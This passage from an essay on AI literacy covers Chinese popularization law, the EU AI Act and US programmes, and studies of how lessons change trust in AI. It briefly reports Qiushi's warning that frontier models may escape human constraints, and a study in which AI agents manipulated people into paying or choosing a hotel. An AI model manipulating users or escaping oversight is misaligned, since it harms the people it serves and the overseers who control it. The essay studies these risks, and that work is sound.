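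Two months later the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, took a much graver view. Its November 2026 essay, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence", Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A national standards committee's 2024 AI safety framework had already listed the possibility that AI might become uncontrollable.

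The Chinese authorities discuss loss of control in documents for officials and specialists, while a prominent speaker on public education discouraged alarm about it. Gong may sincerely disagree with *Qiushi*, as many specialists would, and in that case a good lesson would tell people about the disagreement. But Articles 35 and 36 give a museum or a blogger a reason to wait for the official view. Anyone who had published *Qiushi*'s warning in September might have wondered whether an official would call it erroneous.

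### The gene-edited babies

Public reaction did once change what state media said about a technology. On 26 November 2018 the website of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, announced that the world's first gene-edited babies had been born in China and called this a historic breakthrough in using gene editing to prevent disease. The scientist He Jiankui had altered the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV.

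The same day, 122 Chinese scientists signed an open letter condemning the experiment, and angry comments spread on Weibo. The website removed its article. Within days state media had switched from celebrating the experiment to reporting its condemnation, and the government had ordered He to stop his work. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos.

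The law changed as well as the tone. It is hard to say how much the public contributed, because the scientists' letter, criticism from abroad and anger online all came within about a day. The outcry also came after the babies had been born, and only because journalists and He himself had made the experiment known. An investigation by Guangdong province then blamed He for seeking personal fame and evading supervision, which drew attention away from why nobody had stopped the work earlier.

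In an online survey that Sun Yat-sen University published shortly before the news broke, more than 60 per cent of about 4,700 respondents supported editing embryos to treat or prevent disease. The respondents and the protesters may have been different people, but if they overlapped much, many Chinese citizens could approve of a technology and still recognize a reckless use of it, which is what oversight of AI requires.

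On genetically modified food, by contrast, newspapers adopted the government's position, but most of the public did not. In the gene-editing case, policy was unsettled and respected scientists had openly sided with the critics. Critics of a state-backed AI project could not count on either condition.

### Critics of one-way teaching

Chinese scholars have long criticized top-down popularization. In 2009 Liu Huajie, a philosopher of science at Peking University, described three models of science popularization. In the first, the state broadcasts from the centre to the masses. The second, the deficit model, takes the standpoint of the scientific community. The third is democratic and starts with citizens. Liu saw the first as the traditional Chinese approach and argued for moving towards the third.

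Some officials now use part of this language. At the September forum Guo Zhe, director of the China Science and Technology Museum, said that one-way instruction no longer meets the needs of the time and that museums should teach people to ask questions. Xu Xing, a palaeontologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted less rote teaching, and warned that the concentration of computing power and data could leave advanced research to a few organizations. A museum could address Guo's complaint about teaching methods with better exhibits, but visitors could do very little about the concentration of power Xu described by asking good questions there.

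The older view persists. At a panel hosted by Guo's museum that same week, the engineer Xu Weilin said that many advanced technologies had once gone unused because the public understood too little, and argued that innovation needs society's understanding, recognition and acceptance (孙 (2026), *AI时代如何提升全民科学素质？*). This is nearly the original deficit model, in words very close to those of Article 32.

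The public may want a say in science and technology more than either camp wants to give it one. In the 2024 literacy survey, 89.6 per cent agreed that the government should hold hearings and use other means to let people take part more effectively in decisions about science and technology. A smaller share were confident in China's AI. But agreeing with such a statement is easy, and few respondents had probably ever been to a hearing. Gao and colleagues present the figure as evidence of public support for innovation. They conclude that popularization should increase citizens' "understanding, recognition and support" of AI, and do not recommend hearings.

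## What do AI literacy laws and programmes outside China ask people to learn?

AI literacy programmes in Europe and the United States mostly ask people to learn to use AI well. They do not openly aim to win public "recognition and support", as Chinese law allows popularization of major projects to do. Using AI well is only one of four things that teaching about AI can cover. A job applicant, for example, could learn to use a chatbot to improve her covering letter, or to understand how an employer's software ranks applicants. She could also learn to protect herself, for example by checking that the chatbot has not invented a qualification, or to hold people to account, by finding out why the software rejected her and complaining to a regulator if the reason was unlawful.

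### Europe's duty on employers

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, required organizations that supply AI systems or use them at work to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff, as well as contractors and others who ran the systems on their behalf, had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The duty applied to all such organizations from 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*.

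The Act's preamble gives AI literacy a broader purpose, listing "democratic control" among the reasons for it (Recital 20, in the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy*, 2024). The Act's definition of AI literacy, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the people whom AI systems affect. But Article 4 only required employers to consider those people when training staff, and did not require anyone to teach them.

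National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, were due to start enforcing the AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU AI Act on 3 August 2026. The Act sets no fine for breaching Article 4, though the authorities have other powers (Cabral, 2025). The law firm Burges Salmon says employers did not have to measure what their staff knew. People could in principle go to court before August 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As*.

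The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement was to begin, so regulators never enforced the original wording. Organizations now have to support AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any particular level. They must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and on whom. The European Commission has to publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states coordinate their policy, has to recommend common objectives.

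The legal change is smaller than it looks, because "to their best extent" already required effort more than results. But the new wording omits "sufficient". An inspector could once have asked a hospital why it thought an hour's video was enough training for staff who used a diagnostic system. Now the hospital can answer that the video supported their literacy, and it is unclear how an inspector would disprove that.

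The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the change by the burden on smaller firms, and adds that literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The point about small firms is reasonable, but the second is weak, because the law was needed for firms that would not otherwise make training a priority. Negotiators also had the option of a purely voluntary model, which would have been weaker still. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the survival of Article 4, though AI Campus is a German platform for AI courses and benefits from demand for them.

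Article 4 comes closest to accountability when it covers employees who check an AI system's decisions before they take effect. The Commission's guidance doesn't exempt them. According to the blog Data Protection Report, they need literacy more than others do, because they can't properly oversee a system they don't understand. Article 26 requires users of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the Act does allow fines for violating this article. But the Omnibus also delayed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the overseer will work for the organization that bought the system.

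### The United States puts competitiveness first

President Trump's executive order of April 2025, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (White House, 2025), says young people need AI skills so that the United States "remains a global leader". The White House's *AI education* page speaks of maintaining "global dominance". The order's policy statement promotes AI literacy to develop "an AI-ready workforce" and the next generation of innovators.

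The order binds federal agencies, not schools, so it influences schools mainly through funding. The education secretary had 90 days to explain how schools could spend federal grants on AI, including AI-based teaching materials and tutoring, and 120 days to give AI priority in some grants for teacher training. Agencies also had to organize a national AI competition for pupils and teachers.

The order mentions critical thinking twice but does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "privacy" or "bias". It describes the pupils' future as responsible participation "in the workforce" and does not mention their role as voters. A few pages can't settle a curriculum, and a teacher may use the order's money for a thorough course on AI's failures, but nothing in the order gives the teacher a reason to do so.

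Companies have a formal role in it. Agencies must seek partnerships with "leading AI industry organizations", universities and nonprofits to write online lessons, and must try to use industry commitments to pay for them. By the end of June 2025, more than 60 companies and other organizations, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had signed a White House pledge to supply money, materials, tools or teacher training. In July, the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Schools gain up-to-date expertise they could not otherwise afford. However, their lessons on when to trust a chatbot come from firms that sell them and have no commercial reason to teach pupils when a school should refuse to buy one.

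In March 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much American research, extended the effort to adults. NSF's *TechAccess* (2026) offers up to 56 state and territorial hubs $1 million a year each for three years, with a possible fourth. The programme, AI-Ready America, aims to make all Americans "AI-literate and AI-ready", meaning able to understand, apply and create with AI. Its other three goals are to have businesses adopt AI, local governments use it in public services, and workers apply it. The NSF wants to "dismantle barriers that slow AI adoption", but does not ask whether some of them, such as a city's rules on buying software, might exist for a good reason.

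The NSF defines AI literacy as starting with the questions "Why AI?" and "When AI?", and a good trainer could let people answer "not here". But the measures of success favour adoption. They include the number of people trained, the number of small businesses and public bodies helped, and the hours or dollars saved by adopting AI. A hub that talked a county out of buying a bad system for ranking benefit claims could record one organization assisted and no savings. None of the listed measures tests whether trainees can tell a good system from a bad one.

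The NSF also tells the hubs to draw on the Department of Labor's AI literacy framework, one of the four in which Lund and Teel found little about taking part in AI governance. Training across the country will therefore probably have the same gap.

### A voluntary course from Finland

In 2018, the University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a technology company, launched Elements of AI, a free, voluntary online course on the basics of AI. They wanted to teach 1 per cent of Finns, about 55,000 people. In 2019, when Finland held the EU presidency, it offered the course to the whole EU and extended the target to 1 per cent of EU citizens, more than four million people. About a million people worldwide had signed up by 2023.

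The motive was partly economic, since Finnish ministers argued that a small country could not outspend the United States or China on developing AI but could be among the best at applying it. Yet the course hardly teaches people to operate AI products, so a programme motivated by competitiveness does not have to focus on adoption. Students learn about search, probability, machine learning and neural networks through short exercises that need no programming, and a final chapter covers bias, privacy and jobs.

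The organizers usually publicize enrolment, which is much larger than the number who finish. By December 2018 only about 10,500 people had completed the course, at least 4,000 of them living outside Finland, according to Politico. To pass, students must do 90 per cent of the exercises and get at least half of them right. Passing therefore shows more than attendance, but it does not show what students knew beforehand, and no published trial seems to have compared them with similar people who did not take the course.

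### Nineteen competences for schools

The European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA school tests, launched an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools on 18 June 2026. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries had commented on the draft, according to *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026). Schools don't have to follow the framework, but the Omnibus mentions that the Commission and governments could use it when they support companies under Article 4, so it may also influence training for adults.

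The AILit Framework lists 19 competences, with classroom examples. The table sorts them by what pupils mainly have to do for each, though several could go in two rows.

| Purpose | Competences | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | 7 | Prompting a chatbot for feedback; choosing which steps of a task to hand over |
| Understanding AI | 6 | Spotting where AI is at work; explaining how biased data skew results |
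| Protecting oneself | 2 | Checking an output before accepting it; noticing when recommendations are too narrow |
| Judging or improving a system | 4 | Testing a system against set criteria; weighing who benefits and who loses |
| Holding makers to account | 0 | |

None of the 19 competences requires pupils to request information about a system, appeal against its decision or complain to a regulator. One background statement is that people should audit and regulate AI systems, but it accompanies only one competence, in which pupils practise by improving tools themselves. Pupils therefore learn to act as designers, which few of them will become, and get no practice in challenging a system as citizens.

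In other respects these lessons are far better preparation for scrutinising AI than the American programmes. Pupils read model cards, in which developers describe a system's training data, intended uses and limits. They look at how "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies may keep people using a chatbot, and discuss how companies and institutions use AI to serve their own interests. Rowe adds that pupils should learn when not to use AI, because refusing it can be a responsible choice.

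The framework is less open on questions that divide specialists. Pupils make posters or videos to correct "myths", such as the idea that AI understands as humans do. Hardly any researchers think AI understands exactly as humans do, but many disagree about whether, and in what sense, it understands at all. The lessons teach as fact that it does not. None of the competences covers AI systems that their operators cannot control, a subject Chinese popularizers also tend to avoid. The AILit Framework also retains a trace of the deficit model, because it treats "anxiety and misconceptions" as one barrier to AI literacy, although some anxiety about AI is well founded.

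Companies had some part in this framework, though a smaller one than in the American programmes. The German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), credits CodeAI with project management, research and drafting. CodeAI, formerly Code.org, is an American nonprofit whose large donors have included Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An employee of the computer maker Lenovo sat on the expert group until March 2025. This gives some support to Lund and Teel's suspicion that AI companies influence AI curricula. But the framework also teaches children how chatbots hook their users, so it does not simply promote the companies' products.

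### Why teach use first?

Supporters of teaching people to use AI point first to jobs. The World Economic Forum (2025) wants pupils to learn algorithmic thinking, prompt engineering (writing effective instructions for an AI system) and how bias enters data, alongside human skills such as empathy and judgment. In *Learning AI primarily through use*, Michael Rowe argues on educational grounds that students need some basic knowledge of how AI systems work, and then develop their ability by using AI on the subject they are studying, without a separate course.

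This has an advantage for teaching discernment. A history student who asks a chatbot about a war she has just studied can see its mistakes at once, and practice with feedback helped players of misinformation games tell true headlines from false ones. Young people also already use AI, which gives lessons a good source of examples. In a 2025 survey by Google and the agency Livity, which the German edition cites, 88 per cent of Europeans aged 13 to 15 used AI tools for learning or creative tasks at least a few times a week.

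But the same document says that interacting with AI tools does not by itself develop AI literacy. Rowe's method depends on a teacher who knows the subject and corrects the errors, but a student who asks about a war she has never studied gets no such feedback.

Critics want "critical AI literacy", which focuses on the interests behind AI and the option of rejecting it. In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest and colleagues compare universities' embrace of AI products to society's earlier embrace of tobacco, and complain that people in higher education cannot treat rejection as a valid position. The comparison is overdone, since tobacco offers nothing as useful as a translation. But they are right about rejection, because people cannot learn to judge AI from lessons that only allow them to adopt it.

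The better argument against teaching use first is that pupils cannot learn by use about systems they will never operate, and for most pupils these include some of the systems with the most power over their lives, such as the software that ranks job applications. A school with only ten hours for AI may also never get past prompting if it starts there, much as China's textbook reform changed the content of politics lessons but not the teaching methods. Schools can reasonably teach chatbots through use first if they fix the hours for other systems in advance.

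### A test in 2029

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will assess "Media & AI Literacy" for the first time in 2029, according to AI Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). The OECD plans to give pupils a simulated internet with social media and generative AI tools. The new AI literacy framework for schools is meant to contribute to the assessment.

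PISA's media and AI literacy assessment will be the only measure among these programmes that tests large representative samples on what they can do, whether or not they took a course. If pupils face reliable and unreliable material together, and the OECD reports both kinds of error, the results could show which countries' pupils can tell the two apart and which tend to trust or doubt whatever they see. The assessment will be much worse at showing whether lessons made the difference. Media and AI literacy is PISA's "innovative domain", a subject that has usually changed with each round, so there will be no earlier score to compare with and perhaps no later one. Governments that want to know what their AI lessons achieved would have to start testing their own pupils now, before every school teaches the subject. They would also have to add questions that the 19 competences do not suggest, such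 as where a 15-year-old's parents could challenge a decision that an AI system helped to make.

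## What changes when people are taught about AI?

Governments that pay for AI lessons usually expect people who learn about AI to want more of it. In an online survey of 301 people reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), 64 per cent also predicted that people who know more about AI want to use it more, and 17 per cent predicted the opposite. All 36 executives surveyed at a big European insurer said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI. The researchers then ran seven studies, which mostly found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it.

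### The appeal of magic

In six of the studies, Tully and colleagues gave people a multiple-choice test on AI with 17 or 25 questions. They also measured "receptivity", people's inclination to use AI. The table shows the correlation between the two in five studies, calculated from the published regression results.

| Study | Who took part | What counted as receptivity | Correlation with AI literacy |
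|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Residents' readiness to adopt AI | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online respondents | Interest in AI products | −0.07 |

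The largest figure, from the comparison of countries, is the least convincing. It relies on an index of "AI talent" that combines job titles, online courses and programming activity. The index describes a country's specialists, but the opinions came from ordinary residents. The link between the two remained after adjustments for income, schooling and life expectancy, but 27 countries are too few to rule out other explanations.

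Tully and colleagues think that AI seems magical to people who don't understand it. Someone who sees a computer predict which jokes people will find funny may suppose that it has a sense of humour, and feel awe. Someone who knows that software can do this by matching patterns feels less awe and less interest in the product. In the fourth and fifth studies, people with lower scores found AI more magical, and this statistically accounted for much of their greater interest. They were more interested even though they rated AI as less capable than high scorers did and were more afraid of its effect on humanity.

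The seventh study tested the explanation more directly. Tully and colleagues randomly assigned 1,006 people to consider either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as feeling or humour, or tasks that need only qualities machines share, such as logic. On the human tasks, people who knew less about AI were again more inclined to prefer it to a person. On the other tasks, people who knew more were more inclined to prefer AI. The people who knew more seem to have been choosier about where to use AI, which is part of good judgment. But the researchers didn't check whether AI did any of the tasks well, so the study can't show that these people chose correctly.

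The researchers advise companies to target consumers who know little about AI and to play up its magic. According to an earlier abstract on Longoni's university page, keeping "an aura of magic" around AI could help adoption. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that this tactic may lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do. A government that wanted only adoption would be tempted to do the same, since on these figures a dazzling exhibition would increase adoption more than a good course.

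Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the third study, which asked people what they had actually used. He reproduced the overall link but found that it came mainly from less familiar products, such as image generators, website builders and meditation apps. His model predicts that someone who scores far below average on the test has a 50 per cent chance of never having used such a tool, compared with 82 per cent for someone far above average. The chance differs less for writing assistants like ChatGPT, at 27 per cent for the low scorer and 35 per cent for the high scorer. The link for writing assistants became statistically significant with the original paper's adjustments, so it probably exists but is weak.

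Careless answering might explain some of this. For each of the less familiar tools, between 65 and 78 per cent of respondents had never used it, so anyone who clicked at random would appear to have used unusually many of these tools and would also fail the test. The survey checked for attention only at the beginning.

### Lessons can push approval either way

Nobody in Tully's studies was taught about AI. People who already knew about AI may have differed from the rest in many other ways, so we can't use the studies to predict what a course would do.

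Approval of AI rose in one evaluation of actual teaching and fell in another. *Orientation Sessions Regarding Application of Artificial Intelligence in Obstetric Nursing* reports on nearly 800 Egyptian nursing students who attended sessions on what AI can do in their field. The share who supported using AI in obstetrics and gynaecology rose from 44.6 to 64.2 per cent at one university and from 40.3 to 52.3 per cent at the other. The study had no untaught comparison group. At the first university, the share who thought AI improved students' academic performance also rose, from 38.9 to 65.3 per cent. A session on obstetrics can't have offered much evidence about that, so the students seem to have come away feeling warmer about AI in general.

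*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with about 600 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Those who saw a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions then knew more about ChatGPT and trusted it less than the control group did. On a five-point scale, their intention to ask it about riskier health problems averaged 2.4 after the animation and 2.7 after the images, compared with 3.1 in the control group. Their intention to ask about low-risk problems didn't change.

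This is one of the most encouraging results for teachers, because people became more cautious only where caution was useful. However, it covers what people said they would do, not what they did when they were worried. The contrast with Egypt also suggests that what a lesson teaches matters more than whether people receive one, so a sponsor can probably choose whether approval rises or falls.

The review *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education (2026)* is more optimistic, and concludes that AI literacy recalibrates trust instead of simply raising it. It cites research in which general digital literacy increased people's trust in medical AI while AI literacy reduced it. That reduction is an improvement only if people had trusted the medical AI too much, and they may have trusted some of it too little.

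### What pupils learn

Lessons about AI seem to raise scores on measures of AI literacy. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy (2026)*, a meta-analysis of 57 results from 16 articles, found an average gain of 0.89 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical pupil who had the lessons would score higher than about 81 per cent of those who hadn't. *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms* found almost the same figure, 0.90, from 64 Korean studies carried out between 2019 and 2023.

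Gains of that size are rare in education and deserve some suspicion. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* re-examined 67 meta-analyses on a related question, whether AI tools help people learn other subjects. It found strong evidence of severe publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished. Studies of AI lessons may have the same problem.

Scores also depend on how closely the test follows the lesson. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited (2025)* studied trainees on a robotics programme that included training for AI users. Afterwards, they did significantly better on quizzes about each unit, but not on two broader tests of AI literacy. The groups were tiny (the first had 13 people), so the broader tests could easily have missed a modest gain. Still, a ministry that tests pupils with questions from its own textbook will probably see a larger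 gain than it would with a broader test.

Interactive lessons about AI don't seem to be consistently better than static ones. *Thinking Like a Scientist (2025)* compared interactive simulations of AI with static material. Both improved people's answers on some topics, and which one worked better depended on the topic.

### Feeling literate

Many studies of AI literacy ask people how much they know instead of testing them. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* reports that 139 students rated their own AI literacy 0.98 standard deviations higher after a course, a larger gain than the average in the school studies.

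People's ratings of their own AI literacy barely predict how well they do on a test. *Beyond AI Literacy (2026)* pooled the results comparing the two and found a correlation of 0.055. Of two people, the one with the higher self-rating will also have the higher test score about 52 times in 100. The estimate rests on only three results covering 2,765 people, and one result carries 77 per cent of the weight. The true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.16, which would still make self-rating a poor substitute for a test.

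Self-ratings and test scores can relate to attitudes in opposite ways. *Artificial intelligence in nursing*, a review, describes a survey of 205 nursing students whose scores on a self-rating scale correlated with favourable attitudes to AI at 0.32 to 0.52. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship (2025)* likewise found that readers who rated their AI literacy highly were more tolerant of text written with AI. People who like AI probably also feel that they understand it. In Tully's studies, by contrast, people with better test results were usually less keen to use AI. A government that relied on self-ratings, as China's national survey did for AI, could therefore see "literacy" and approval rise together and take this as proof that knowledge removes doubt.

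Feeling literate about AI may also make people careless. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who worked with ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those with more AI literacy overestimated the most.

### Catching AI's mistakes

People often follow AI advice even when it is wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model chosen because it usually got the questions wrong. People without the model answered 27 per cent of questions correctly, while those who could consult it answered 9 per cent correctly, and only 16 per cent when they were paid for accuracy.

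Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson on AI's limitations with Estonian students in their last year of school. All of them read an introduction to ChatGPT. Half, chosen at random, also read how it predicts words, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely. Each student then solved eight maths puzzles while seeing ChatGPT's answers, four of which were wrong.

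*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson with French pupils aged 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, small groups predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it on a chatbot, judged the reply and revised the prompt. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

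Both studies measured how often students accepted something sound and how often they accepted something faulty. The last column gives d', the measure of discernment, calculated from the group averages.

| | Accepted when sound (%) | Accepted when faulty (%) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, introduction only | 80.9 | 55.9 | 0.73 |
| Estonia, text on limitations | 63.2 | 48.7 | 0.37 |
| France, no workshop | 79.2 | 66.7 | 0.38 |
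| France, workshop | 74.4 | 51.5 | 0.62 |

The Estonian text made students more suspicious of ChatGPT whether it was right or wrong, and in particular they rejected more of its correct answers. Their discernment fell by about half, but they felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

The study had only 36 students, so it could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations. The small fall in acceptance of wrong answers could therefore be real. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had rushed through the longer text, which probably left the more conscientious readers in that group.

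The French workshop worked better. Pupils who attended became choosier, mainly about the faulty prompts. After accepting one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others, and they were better at judging whether its replies were correct. But when Clerc and colleagues calculated d' for each pupil, the difference (0.53 against 0.28) was not statistically significant. Their final marks were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. Which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, so the workshop group may have been stronger at science to begin with. Pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their own thinking did not predict how well they did.

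Earlier experiments had suggested that short texts could help people use AI advice better. According to Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance by telling people that a model performed worse on unfamiliar data, and Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text made people less likely to follow bad advice or ignore good advice. Chiang and Yin's text told readers when to be careful, which is more useful than a reminder that AI can be wrong.

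General warnings have worked less well. The psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on sorting images and deliberately let its quality decline. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from their research centre, reports that urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI (2026)* tested a more specific approach, showing ordinary users what a particular model gets wrong. This brought their trust closer to the model's real performance in about half of the analyses.

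Changing how advice is displayed can give the same false impression of progress as a bad lesson. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)*, people in one display condition followed correct advice 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent in another, but they overrode wrong advice only 35.4 per cent of the time, compared with 43.8 per cent. They followed advice more often whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling the difference.

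Practice looks more promising than warnings. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged a long series of AI answers as right or wrong and improved as they went, even when the AI's displayed confidence was misleading. This is consistent with the results of the French workshop and the feedback exercises in misinformation games.

Teachers should also ask which mistake their pupils make. *Do Students Rely on AI? (2025)* studied students who used ChatGPT to answer quiz questions. In 14.6 per cent of cases, they ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, which was more common than following an incorrect one. Teaching these students to be more suspicious of ChatGPT would have made their results worse. As chatbots become more accurate, rejecting correct answers will make up a growing share of people's mistakes unless they change their habits.

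### Resisting persuasion

AI can mislead people without stating anything false. For *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), Fan, Ge and colleagues built a game in which the player acts as a chatbot in training. The player first guesses the next word in a text, then imitates example answers, and finally learns to pick whichever of two acceptable replies earns more reward. The game also shows how training can produce manipulative or stereotyped text. The study randomly assigned about half of its 274 American adults to play the game and the rest to watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each then talked to an AI agent that asked for a charity donation, tried to extract money for no stated reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

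The players had 42 per cent lower odds of doing what the agent wanted than the people who watched the history video, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. If the agents had persuaded half of the video group, they would have persuaded about 37 per cent of the players. Players also rated their own AI literacy higher, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

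Fan and colleagues see signs that players resisted selectively. Among people who paid, players gave more than non-players to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the swindler ($43 against $61). But these averages exclude everyone who refused to pay, and the game affected who refused. Players were less likely to comply in all three situations, including the one with the charity. Better discernment should have reduced payments to the swindler without reducing donations, so some of the effect was probably general wariness. That wariness may still be worthwhile if swindlers greatly outnumber charities in people's inboxes.

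### Which risks people notice

Most of these lessons deal with mistakes that a user can see on the screen. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 Americans about incidents involving a fictional chatbot. In one, the chatbot left Kenya out of a list of African countries beginning with K. People widely recognized failures that show up in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin when developers collect data improperly or make other decisions about design and release.

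Li and colleagues conclude that someone can be good at using AI without knowing anything about how it causes harm before it reaches them. This is a serious problem for programmes that teach through use, because prompting won't show a pupil where the training data came from. Regulators and journalists need the public's attention on decisions such as where to get that data, which people can't discover for themselves.

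Specialist training doesn't necessarily help people to spot risks in practice. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) surveyed 139 students, most of them graduate students and nearly all at one American university. The students first rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as bias and loss of privacy. Then they read descriptions of ten applications, such as a platform that ranks job applicants. The descriptions didn't mention what might go wrong. Students who specialized in AI were more worried than others about the named risks, but saw less risk in the applications and were more willing to adopt them.

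Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation". They may be right, but a study can show that people underestimate a risk only if somebody has measured the risk independently, and their survey had no correct answers. An engineer who rates a smart-home assistant as fairly safe may have overlooked its microphones, or may know better than a psychology student how the company could secure them. The same problem affects the wider literature, which disagrees about how knowledge relates to perceived risk. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that people who know more about AI underestimate its risks, while Li and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks.

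Kieslich and colleagues' own survey suggests that people can contribute a good deal to oversight of AI without taking a course. In it, a representative sample of 488 Germans named a wide range of risks and benefits of using AI to give legal advice or settle disputes, and weighed them against each other. People can question whether AI should decide a custody case, for example, without knowing how it works.

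### Warnings about catastrophe

For severe risks, such as loss of human control over AI, studies should measure people's concern and their support for rules on developers rather than how carefully they use a chatbot.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk, a conversation between two sides and questions. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, half said afterwards that there was at least a 70 per cent chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment. Of the same group, 96 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

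The effect depended on what people already knew. Among people new to the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. Trust in a source tends to matter most to people who know little about a hazard, so newcomers may have been taking the speakers' word for it.

Soares co-wrote the book, so he was promoting its message as well as judging its effect. The audience had chosen to come, and the survey had no comparison group. The survey also asked for views on a question with no agreed answer, so it can't show whether the newcomers ended up nearer the truth. A ministry that held the same event with an optimistic speaker might well move newcomers just as far the other way.

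Specialists also seem harder to persuade through reading. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)*, AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading short texts on AI safety, but the data were too weak to show that the texts caused the change.

The best controlled evidence comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. This weakens the objection that teaching people about extreme risks would distract them from present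 harms.

Concern of this kind is probably linked to support for regulation. Kieslich and colleagues cite studies in which people who saw more risk in AI preferred stronger regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds (2025)* reports a national American survey in which people who perceived more risk, and those who trusted the government more, were more supportive of slowing AI development and banning certain advanced systems. Those who trusted AI companies more were less supportive. The survey can't show whether trust or policy views came first, but if trust in companies reduces support for regulation, even accurate lessons could weaken demand for oversight by improving the industry's reputation.

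These experiments don't show how long such effects last. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at the event, and survey experiments normally record opinions minutes after people have read the text. The suspicion produced by one misinformation game had disappeared after nine weeks, so a change measured on the same evening may not last until the next election. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what people can, was almost absent from the empirical work.

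### Few studies measure judgment, and none counts action

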